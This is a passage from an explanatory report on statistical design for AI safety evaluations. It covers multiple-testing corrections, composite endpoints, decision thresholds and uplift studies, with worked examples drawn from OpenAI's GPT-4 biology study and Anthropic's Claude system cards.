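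Researchers often do not correct for having several primary outcomes. Stringer, Payne and colleagues (2024), in *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials*, reviewed 147 trials published in 2019 and 2020. Most (101) had a single primary outcome, and ten did not designate any. Of the 33 with several, 26 made no correction. This is a fault only if success on any one outcome would have been enough for the trial to count as a success, so a reader needs to know the decision rule as well as the number of primary outcomes.

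### Composites and the gravest component

A composite endpoint counts an event if any of several listed outcomes occurs. Heart trials often use one that combines heart attack, stroke and death. A composite records more events than any single component would, and it needs only one test, so there is no multiple-testing problem. The FDA considers it a fair summary when the components are of roughly similar importance, but warns that a composite can improve while its most important component gets worse.

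Suppose a developer builds a safety index by running 1,000 conversations with each of two models and counting those that contain any of three harms. The figures are invented, and no conversation contains more than one harm.

| Harm | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 80 | 40 |
| Disclosure of private data | 30 | 25 |
| Dangerous help with biology | 10 | 16 |
| Conversations with any harm | 120 (12.0%) | 81 (8.1%) |

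The index falls by almost a third, and a standard test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.004. Yet dangerous help with biology rises by 60%. That rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but 26 events are too few to tell us much about whether the true rate changed. The FDA notes that tests of single components usually lack power because researchers choose the sample size to suit the composite.

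Weighting the harms makes the value judgement visible but doesn't remove it. If a dangerous biology answer counts *w* times as much as either of the other harms, the old model scores 110 + 10*w* and the new one 65 + 16*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 7.5, so someone who thinks a dangerous biology answer is five times as bad as an insult will prefer the new model, and someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad will prefer the old one. The developer therefore has to choose the weights before seeing the counts, and publish each component alongside the total.

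Composites that record only the first event in each case can also hide later events. In RENAAL, a kidney trial that the FDA uses as an example, 52% of first events were a doubling of blood creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), 19% were end-stage kidney disease and 29% were deaths. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who later died appears only in the 52%. Similarly, if evaluators classify an agent's run by its first violation, a run that discloses a phone number and then transfers money to an attacker counts only as a privacy failure. Evaluators can avoid this by counting every event of each kind.

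### Guardrails and secondary endpoints

One primary endpoint with guardrails is often the best arrangement for a release decision. A guardrail is an endpoint that must not get worse by more than a stated margin for the primary result to count as a success. The standard example is refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect jailbreak score.

The nearest thing to a guardrail in the FDA's guidance, which doesn't use that term, is the non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin. Researchers have to reject that hypothesis to pass, so a small, noisy study will usually fail. Many informal guardrails instead pass a model unless the data show a significant worsening, which makes a small, noisy study the easiest to pass. In the invented table of five benchmarks, refusals of harmless requests rose from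 6% to 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 6.3. Since the interval includes zero, the informal rule would pass the new model. A non-inferiority test would pass it only if the developer had set the margin above 6.3 points.

Guardrails resemble co-primary endpoints in their effect on error rates. A study that requires a model to pass all of them needs no correction for multiplicity, but each one lowers the chance of approving a good model. With 80% power on the primary endpoint and 90% on each of two independent guardrails, that chance is about 65%. This is a reason to use few guardrails and give each one enough test items.

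Secondary endpoints can only support additional claims, such as that the new model also discloses less private data. They cannot block a release. The FDA recommends keeping the list short, because each added endpoint either makes the multiple-testing correction stricter or moves other endpoints later in the testing order.

The developer can choose between the two roles by asking whether a bad result on the measure would reverse the decision. Drug researchers often make deaths a secondary endpoint when they expect too few to test. Dangerous biology answers are similarly rare, but making them secondary would allow a release based on the jailbreak result even if the rate of dangerous answers had doubled. They should be a guardrail, which will require more biology items than the 500 in the table.

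### Four correction procedures on the same p-values

When several endpoints can each support a claim, the plan needs a procedure that keeps the overall risk of a false claim at the chosen level, usually 5% for two-sided tests. The FDA describes eight such procedures and doesn't recommend any one of them for all purposes. Comparing four of them shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer tests a new safeguard on four endpoints and all four improve, with the invented p-values below.

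| Endpoint | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.015 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Private data | 0.030 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hateful language | 0.070 | no | no | no | no |
| Planted instructions | 0.004 | yes | yes | not tested | yes |

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% equally among the four tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.0125, and only planted instructions pass. The method works however the endpoints are related, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The shares can also be unequal. If the developer had assigned 40% of the total to jailbreaks, 30% to private data, 20% to hateful language and 10% to planted instructions, the thresholds would have been 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, and jailbreaks would have passed too.

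Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each success. Here, 0.004 passes because it is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and 0.015 passes because it is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The procedure stops at 0.030, which is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. Holm's procedure gives the same protection as equal-share Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. The FDA still sees a use for Bonferroni on primary endpoints, because it can leave more power for the secondary ones. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) provides an example of Holm's procedure from AI research, though not from safety. In their protocol for measuring how the choice of language affects the cost and accuracy of a model's reasoning, Zhu and Wang put five hypotheses under a single Holm correction before reporting any results.

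In a fixed sequence, the developer lists the endpoints in order beforehand and tests each at the full 5% level until one fails. Here the order follows the table. Jailbreaks and private data pass, hateful language fails, and planted instructions are never tested, although they have the smallest p-value of the four. The method suits a developer who is confident about the order, but a strong result can go untested if that confidence is misplaced.

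Gatekeeping sorts the endpoints into families and tests a later family only if the earlier one succeeds. Suppose jailbreaks and private data are co-primary, and the other two endpoints are secondary. Both primary endpoints pass at 5%, so the secondary family can be tested. Under Holm's procedure, the smaller secondary p-value, 0.004, is below its threshold of 0.025 and passes. The other, 0.070 for hateful language, is above its threshold of 0.05 and fails. The developer can claim three improvements. If hateful language had been co-primary with jailbreaks, the primary family would have failed and the developer could have claimed none.

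Each set of verdicts is legitimate if the developer chose the procedure, the order and the families in advance. A developer who waited to see the p-values could find a procedure to support any of the three smaller ones, and the 5% limit would no longer hold. The FDA also describes resampling methods for strongly related endpoints, which safety scores from the same model may be. These methods use the study's data to estimate how the results vary together. They can detect more true effects than Bonferroni or Holm but usually require a large sample.

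### Which error a correction guards against

All four procedures limit the chance of announcing an effect that isn't there. This is the right protection for a developer who tests a safeguard on ten endpoints and plans to advertise any improvement. In testing for dangerous capabilities, however, a model is usually cleared only if it passes every test, and the error that matters most is clearing a dangerous model.

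Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each for a different dangerous capability and each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless model will set off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if a model has one of the ten capabilities, and the test for it has 80% power, the model will pass all ten tests at most 20% of the time. Adding tests for other capabilities cannot raise this false clearance rate, because they can only add alarms.

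Suppose the developer applies a Bonferroni correction to reduce false alarms. Each test must now reach the 0.5% level instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm falls from 40% to about 5%. But if the number of items stays the same, a test that had 80% power at the 5% level has only about 46% at the 0.5% level. The chance of clearing the model with the dangerous capability, which is the error the developer most needed to avoid, can therefore rise from 20% to 54%.

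Collecting more data is a safer way to deal with false alarms. A developer can repeat any test that raises an alarm on a fresh set of items and act only if the second test also raises one. With ten tests, this reduces the chance of a confirmed false alarm to about 2.5%. Requiring a real danger to set off both tests reduces power, so the follow-up has to be larger than the original test.

The developer can also reverse the burden of proof by assuming that each danger is present and clearing the model only if every test rejects that assumption. Testing each danger at the 5% level then limits the chance of clearing a dangerous model to 5%, with no correction for multiple tests, as with co-primary endpoints. But more harmless models will fail. If each of ten independent tests has 90% power to clear a harmless model, all ten will clear it only 35% of the time.

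### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) ran into this conflict. The study recruited 50 biology experts, all with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four groups of 25. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 had the standard version.

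All participants completed the same five written tasks. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored its accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task. It named none of the five measures as primary. On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. GPT-4 showed no clear benefit on the other three measures.

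OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which compare the averages of two groups, for each measure, task and cohort. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was statistically significant, and a second kind of test gave the same result. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore not applied the correction. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

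Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people in each group, an effect large enough to be detected 80% of the time without the correction would be detected about 24% of the time with it. OpenAI warned that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction had hidden a real effect. He argued that Bonferroni is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious question, whether access to the model made people more accurate. He wanted a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test and no correction. He also pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out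 of 10, OpenAI's threshold for concern, when they had GPT-4. He argued that if the model made no difference, the chance of five results in the same direction would be 1 in 32, the same as five tails in a row.

The main objection is sound. A study with one question needs one primary endpoint, and the designers of an early-warning test should not require stronger evidence of danger merely because they measured more things. The coin-toss calculation is weaker, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few stronger people in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have raised its results on several tasks. Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of 25 without it. If five successes were divided between the groups at random, four or more would fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

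Marcus's own list of evidence also shows why the primary measure has to be chosen in advance. He proposed a test of total accuracy, a weighted sum of all five measures, a count of tasks on which GPT-4 helped, and the result on one striking task. Each is defensible, and a critic with the opposite view could have picked the students' smaller gain. OpenAI had not designated total accuracy as primary, so the significant result on that measure was found after the fact and doesn't carry the weight of a planned result. If OpenAI had planned one accuracy test for each cohort, it would have needed to correct for two tests instead of 50.

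OpenAI had largely answered Marcus in its original report. It wrote that standard statistical methods aim to limit false positives, while false negatives may do much more harm in this field. It took its results as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats, and it called for work on how large an effect would be meaningful. It had therefore already conceded that its test was poorly matched to its purpose. OpenAI still claimed too much in its headline, because "at most" implies an upper limit on the effect, and a non-significant result does not set one.

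Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been statistically significant without the correction, but OpenAI, in a footnote, said this only about total accuracy. Walsh also raised a scoring problem that no correction could fix. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps, even if they were right, so two people with very different knowledge could receive similar scores.

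Later work made the argument over this correction less important. Novices who could choose among several 2025 models, with up to 13 hours for the longer tasks, were about four times as accurate on written biology questions as novices with only the internet. The 95% interval ran from 2.6 to 6.9, and an effect that clear would remain statistically significant after a correction for 50 comparisons. In trials of laboratory work, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

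Developers also began to act without waiting for a significant result. In 2025, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that these protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". Under such a rule, doubt about the evidence is a reason to add safeguards, whereas in OpenAI's 2024 analysis it had counted towards a finding of no significant effect.

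## Setting the threshold and writing the decision rule

A decision rule specifies in advance whether uncertainty about the evidence counts for or against a model. It needs a threshold, a method for comparing an uncertain result with that threshold, and an action for every possible result.

### Where thresholds come from

The most direct way to set the threshold is to use the smallest effect of concern, meaning the smallest effect that would change the decision. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends this for uplift trials. It measures uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, and gives a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect to worry about.

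Someone still has to explain why the figure is 5 and not 3. Ratios also give odd results at the extremes. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold gains. If people without AI already succeed more than 20% of the time, a fivefold gain is impossible. If none of them succeeds, any success with AI makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but in a small trial one lucky success would be enough to produce it. It is safer to state the threshold in percentage points as well.

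A second source of thresholds is a reference point, such as human performance or an earlier model. In its May 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used human experts' average score of 22.1% as the threshold on a virology test. Such thresholds are easy to understand, but a model that beats experts on a written test doesn't necessarily enable anyone to do harm. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the virology threshold. Sonnet 4 passed it too, but Anthropic called the test saturated and judged that the model remained below its thresholds of concern. A threshold is part of a decision rule only if crossing it has a consequence.

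METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) presumes that a model has reached the biological risk tier if it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, shows otherwise. METR offers the framework as a template, not necessarily as its ideal. The developers of those three models had added safeguards as a precaution, so the threshold reflects their uncertainty about the risk. If a rule instead compares each model with its predecessor and allows it to be one point worse, five releases can add five points of harm without breaking the rule. Keeping the same reference model throughout prevents this.

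Evaluators can also start from a tolerable level of risk and work backwards to a score. Suppose a developer will accept at most one extra successful attack per century, or 0.01 a year. It estimates that novices make two serious attempts a year and that 1% succeed without AI, which gives 0.02 successes a year. Adding 0.01 would bring the total to 0.03, so the uplift ratio can be at most 1.5. If novices make only one attempt every five years, the same tolerance allows a ratio of 6. These figures are invented, but real calculations depend on similar guesses. Anthropic derived its uplift thresholds from a threat analysis, but acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

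Expert judgement is the fourth source. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days trying to get dangerous help from Anthropic's models. Anthropic set no fixed threshold for this exercise and asked the specialists to report whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. Experts can notice dangers that no score measures. But readers cannot tell what would have led the experts to the opposite opinion, and the experts' standard may shift as they see what the model can do. Evaluators can reduce these problems by having the experts write down, before testing, which findings would change their advice.

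### Deriving the strength of evidence from the costs of error

How strong the evidence must be depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose releasing an unsafe model costs *L* times as much as delaying a safe one unnecessarily, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence. The expected cost of releasing it is *p* × *L*, and the expected cost of delaying it is 1 − *p*. Releasing is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

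*pL* ≤ 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the model is unsafe, so the developer should release the model only when those odds are at most 1 to *L*.

If the odds that the model is unsafe were *O* before the test, they are *O* times the likelihood ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. For release, this ratio must therefore be no more than 1/(*L* × *O*). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this rule from decision theory to safety tests.

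If *L* is 100 and the odds start even (*O* = 1), the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less, which means the result must be at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. At a ratio of exactly 0.01, the probability that the model is unsafe is 1/101, or just under 1%.

Suppose a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is far too weak as evidence of safety. Two independent failures give 1/81 and three give 1/729, so the developer needs three. Each attempt has to start from scratch, because a hundred prompts in which an attacker builds on earlier answers count as only one attempt.

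The starting odds matter as much as the costs:

| Odds that the model is unsafe, before testing | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 to 10 | no evidence needed | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 to 100 | no evidence needed | no evidence needed | 0.1 |

The figures are the largest likelihood ratios that permit release. The formula's main weakness is that a developer that starts out confident enough need not test at all. The developer also pays for a delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a bad release, so its estimate of *L* may be too low. Publishing *L* and *O* lets others dispute them. The formula also doesn't define "unsafe", so evaluators still need one of the four sources above to decide what rate of harm or amount of uplift counts as unsafe.

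### Confidence limits and three verdicts

For the invented table of five benchmarks, one possible rule was to release the new model if harmful compliance fell by at least three percentage points. The observed fall was four points, from 12% to 8%, so the model passed. But the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the true improvement could be much smaller than three points.

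A rule based on the point estimate is also easier to pass by chance when the test is small. Suppose both models really comply with 12% of harmful requests. With 500 items each, chance alone will produce an apparent fall of three points or more about 8% of the time. With 50 items each, it will do so about 32% of the time. If the rule instead requires the whole confidence interval to lie beyond the threshold, a smaller test is harder to pass because its interval is wider.

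The developer also needs to distinguish a model that has failed from a test that was too weak to tell. A rule with three verdicts does this. Suppose the condition for release is that the new model gives dangerous help with biology in less than 3% of cases, and the developer tests 500 items. Using Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, the developer can work out every verdict before running the test:

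| Dangerous answers out of 500 | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | entirely below 3% | condition met |
| 8 to 22 | includes 3% | inconclusive |
| 23 or more | entirely above 3% | condition not met |

Both models' results in the invented table are inconclusive. The new model gave 20 dangerous answers out of 500 (4%, with an interval from 2.6% to 6.1%), and the old model gave 10 (2%, with an interval from 1.1% to 3.6%). The middle row is so wide that the developer can tell, before spending anything, that 500 items are too few for this threshold.

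METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is a real example of the same difficulty. In METR's example framework, a model reaches the tier for AI research if it can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more. METR's standard estimate for Sol was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR's tasks don't exactly match the projects the framework describes, but even if they did, the result would not settle whether Sol had reached eight hours.

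The rule should state what the developer will do after an inconclusive result and how it will try to resolve the doubt. If releasing an unsafe model would do far more harm than a delay, the developer should act as if the model had failed, by keeping the old model or by releasing the new one only with stronger safeguards. It can then test a prespecified set of new items and analyse the results once more. If the result is still inconclusive, the developer should keep to the cautious action until someone designs a better study. For a low-stakes choice, such as between two styles of refusal, the developer could reasonably adopt the cheaper option. In either case, it should commit to the action before it knows which model would benefit.

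### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence rules

A rule that compares two systems also has to specify what kind of difference the evaluation tests for. The table gives the three usual choices for a change in failure rate. A negative change is an improvement, and *m* is the margin, the difference below which the developer treats two results as equal.

| Rule | Claim | What the confidence interval must show |
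|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The new model is better | The whole interval is below zero |
| Non-inferiority | The new model is not worse by *m* or more | The upper limit is below +*m* |
| Equivalence | The models differ by less than *m* in either direction | The whole interval is between −*m* and +*m* |

The same result can pass one rule and fail another. In the table of invented results, disclosures of private data fell from 5% to 3%, with an interval from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 0.4. With a margin of three points, this result shows non-inferiority but neither superiority nor equivalence.

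The right rule depends on the decision. A developer who wants to switch to a faster model needs to know that it is no less safe, so non-inferiority is enough. A developer deciding whether to pay for a new safeguard needs evidence that it works, which calls for superiority. If the safeguard must reduce failures by at least three points to be worth its cost, the whole interval must lie below −3 instead of below zero. Equivalence suits a compressed copy of a model that should behave like the original, or a claim that AI makes no meaningful difference. A developer who planned to show superiority and failed can't validly claim non-inferiority by choosing a margin afterwards, because some margin will always be wide enough.

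### Repeated looks at the data

The error rates so far apply only if evaluators analyse the data once. Suppose they plan to test 500 items but check the results after every 100, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false finding, as an extra endpoint does. If the models are equally good, the risk over five checks is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent endpoints because each later check includes the earlier data. The risk is about 8% with two checks and 19% with ten.

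A stopping rule prevents this by fixing when the evaluators will analyse the data and what result would end the study early. The simplest rule is to analyse the data once, after item 500. If the evaluators want five looks, they can require a p-value below 0.01 at each, which is a Bonferroni correction for the number of looks. Pocock's method accounts for the overlap in data between looks and allows about 0.016 at each. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires extremely strong evidence at the early looks and leaves a threshold of about 0.041 for the last. It suits evaluators who would stop early only for a striking result and want to lose little power at the end.

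Evaluators will raise more false alarms if they end the study at the first sign of danger, and will clear more dangerous models if they end it at the first sign of safety. When clearing a dangerous model is much worse than raising a false alarm, the plan can allow an early stop for danger but require the full sample for a clearance.

Testing successive versions of a model creates the same problem. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time. If a developer tests up to five equally dangerous versions, making small changes after each failure and using fresh items each time, the chance that one passes is about 23%. The developer should therefore count and report every attempt. Extending a study after an inconclusive result is also a second look. A plan that allows for one extension can keep the total error below 5% by testing at the 2.5% level both times.

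### Anthropic's uplift thresholds for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 card contains one of the clearest numerical thresholds any developer has published. In an uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable.

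| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't reach the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It judged Opus 4 close enough that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3", even though Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below 2.8. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, likewise said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe biological risk but had not ruled it out.

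A rule based on confidence limits would have given the same verdict for Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't explain the ± figures where it reports them. If they are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If they are standard errors, it is about 0.8 to 7.5. Both intervals include 2.8, so the result is inconclusive either way. The verdict on Sonnet 4 is less secure, because its interval is about 1.1 to 2.5 if the figures are standard deviations but extends past 5 if they are standard errors.

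Separately, the trial could not have reached the upper threshold of 5. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores in the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. A calculation with a plausible range of control scores would have shown this before the trial.

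Anthropic had defined the measure beforehand, but the grading changed between rounds. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, taken from its system card, whereas it was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Anthropic states the two thresholds alongside the results without dating them, so readers of the card cannot confirm that the thresholds came first. The consequence was clearer, because an existing Anthropic policy linked this level of capability to ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic gave no figure for how close to 2.8 was "sufficiently close", and did not say what it would conclude from a ratio between 2.8 and 5.

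The card's rule for long virology tasks was closer to a full three-verdict rule. A score below 50% ruled out the danger, a score above 80% indicated it, and anything between meant more evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic correctly described Sonnet 4 as below the upper threshold, but both scores were also above the lower one, so the rule required more evaluation. The rule didn't cover models whose two scores fell in different ranges, as Opus 4's did, and Anthropic didn't explain how to combine these tasks with the uplift trial, the expert testing and the written questions. No endpoint was primary, so the final verdict depended on a judgement about all of them. That judgement was cautious for Opus 4, but another developer could use the same freedom to explain away a bad result.

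### The twofold acceleration criterion for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, contains a threshold for a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. Anthropic reports in the executive summary that it measured no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work and that the model is still far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

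Some form of this criterion existed before the September verdict. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 referred to a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy.

The meaning of a 2× figure depends on the estimand, so evaluators have to decide what counts as progress, which earlier period to compare it with and how many months make an acceleration "sustained". Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still, because a company may hire more researchers and buy more computing power while it adopts better AI, and it has no identical company without AI to serve as a control. It could randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI, but faster tasks don't always mean faster research. The executive summary gives neither an estimate of the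 acceleration nor a confidence interval, so its readers can't distinguish an increase of 10% from one of 90%.

Anthropic describes external testing as consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 over ten business days, using five tasks in its capability testing. It considered whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Its evaluation is useful outside evidence about the danger, but it isn't an independent measurement of the 2× criterion.

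Earlier evidence had been weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy, so its verdict depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing response, about 6% of the sample, as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially without automating all of it. A twofold criterion addresses that possibility and is a better threshold than whether AI can do an entire job.

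The decision rule must also state what happens if the threshold is crossed. METR's example framework sets a similar threshold, a model that more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers' work, and specifies what the developer must do. The developer must strengthen security before developing such a model and disclose its capabilities to government bodies and the public. Before using it internally, the developer must also have a governance board and an outside organisation approve the argument that it is safe. Anthropic's executive summary gives the verdict but doesn't state what would have followed from the opposite verdict.

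### Twelve developers' safety frameworks

Most developers' published commitments are less specific than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to score twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how each company will identify and control catastrophic risks. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

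All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development. Outsiders can't predict from such wording what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 51%, so known methods could close much of the gap.

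The scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, and they took their standard from a risk-management framework that one of them helped write. They assessed companies' written commitments, which may be more or less than what the companies do. The criteria also come partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. Still, all the companies did badly on whether their thresholds include a measurable condition, which is easier to check than most of what was scored.

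### Planning uplift studies to catch a danger

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that researchers preregister their studies and plan for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern at the 5% significance level. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, and reporting p-values both with and without the corrections. If a result is not significant, they recommend running an equivalence test before claiming safety.

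Raising the power from 80% to 95% cuts the chance of missing an effect of the planned size from 20% to 5%. A harmless model passes about 95% of the time, so it is then about 19 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the model was equally likely to be harmless or dangerous before the test, a pass justifies release as long as *L*, how many times worse an unsafe release is than a delay, is no more than 19. With 80% power, *L* would have to be below about 5. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the study would need about 99% power.

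High power is useful only if the planned effect is the smallest one of concern. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI. About 80 people in each group would give 95% power to detect a fivefold uplift, but only about 50% power to detect a 2.8-fold uplift, the highest at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. A study planned around a fivefold uplift would therefore miss many uplifts above that level.

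The advice on corrections fits the argument over OpenAI's GPT-4 study, in which a Bonferroni correction made a possible danger harder to detect. But "lenient" doesn't specify how to correct, and reporting both the corrected and uncorrected p-values lets readers choose the one they prefer. The plan must state which p-value determines the verdict. With a single primary endpoint and one analysis, the two p-values are the same.

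Vaccaro and colleagues haven't tested whether studies that follow their proposal lead to better decisions. Larger trials also take months, during which developers may release new models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running new trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set threshold. That would make benchmarks surrogate endpoints, and researchers would need many more uplift trials than they have now to check the predictions.

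### Moved and gamed thresholds

A developer that sets its own threshold can also move it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry. Anthropic has also changed its definitions, replacing simpler statements of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report.

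Changing a threshold can improve it, since the original may turn out to be unreachable, as the ratio of 5 was, or too vague to apply. Stelling and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that an explicit threshold at least makes any weakening visible. Anyone can see a company move a limit from 3% to 5%, whereas it could change its idea of "acceptable" without anyone noticing. To keep changes visible, the company must leave old versions public and explain each change. It should also apply a looser threshold only to models it hasn't yet tested.

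A California law, SB-53, may discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stay below 3% than a promise to act "as appropriate", so developers have a reason to keep their promises vague unless regulators also require measurable thresholds.

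Gaming a threshold is harder to detect than moving it, because the threshold stays the same. A developer could train a model on questions similar to the test, or make little effort to elicit its dangerous abilities. Keeping the test questions secret and giving independent testers enough time and access makes both harder. METR's example framework also calls for strong elicitation efforts, and for safety margins so that precautions begin before a model reaches the dangerous level.

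Secrecy makes thresholds harder to check. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds for biological and similar weapons because they are sensitive, although it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could hold sensitive evaluation plans in a restricted registry and review them before data collection, which would prove when a threshold was set without publishing it.

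A fixed rule can also be too rigid. If Anthropic had applied its 2.8 threshold mechanically to the point estimate, the uplift trial would have counted as evidence that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger protections. A plan can allow for judgement by letting reviewers add precautions after a pass but not waive them after a failure. This will sometimes delay a safe model, but the developer has already accepted such delays if it set *L* well above 1.

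## What a test with no harmful outputs shows

The best result a model can get on most safety tests is no harmful outputs. This result supports the claim that, on requests like those in the test, the harm probably occurs less often than some limit, which evaluators can calculate before they start. Developers can easily overstate the result as showing that the model never produces harmful outputs.

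### The rule of three

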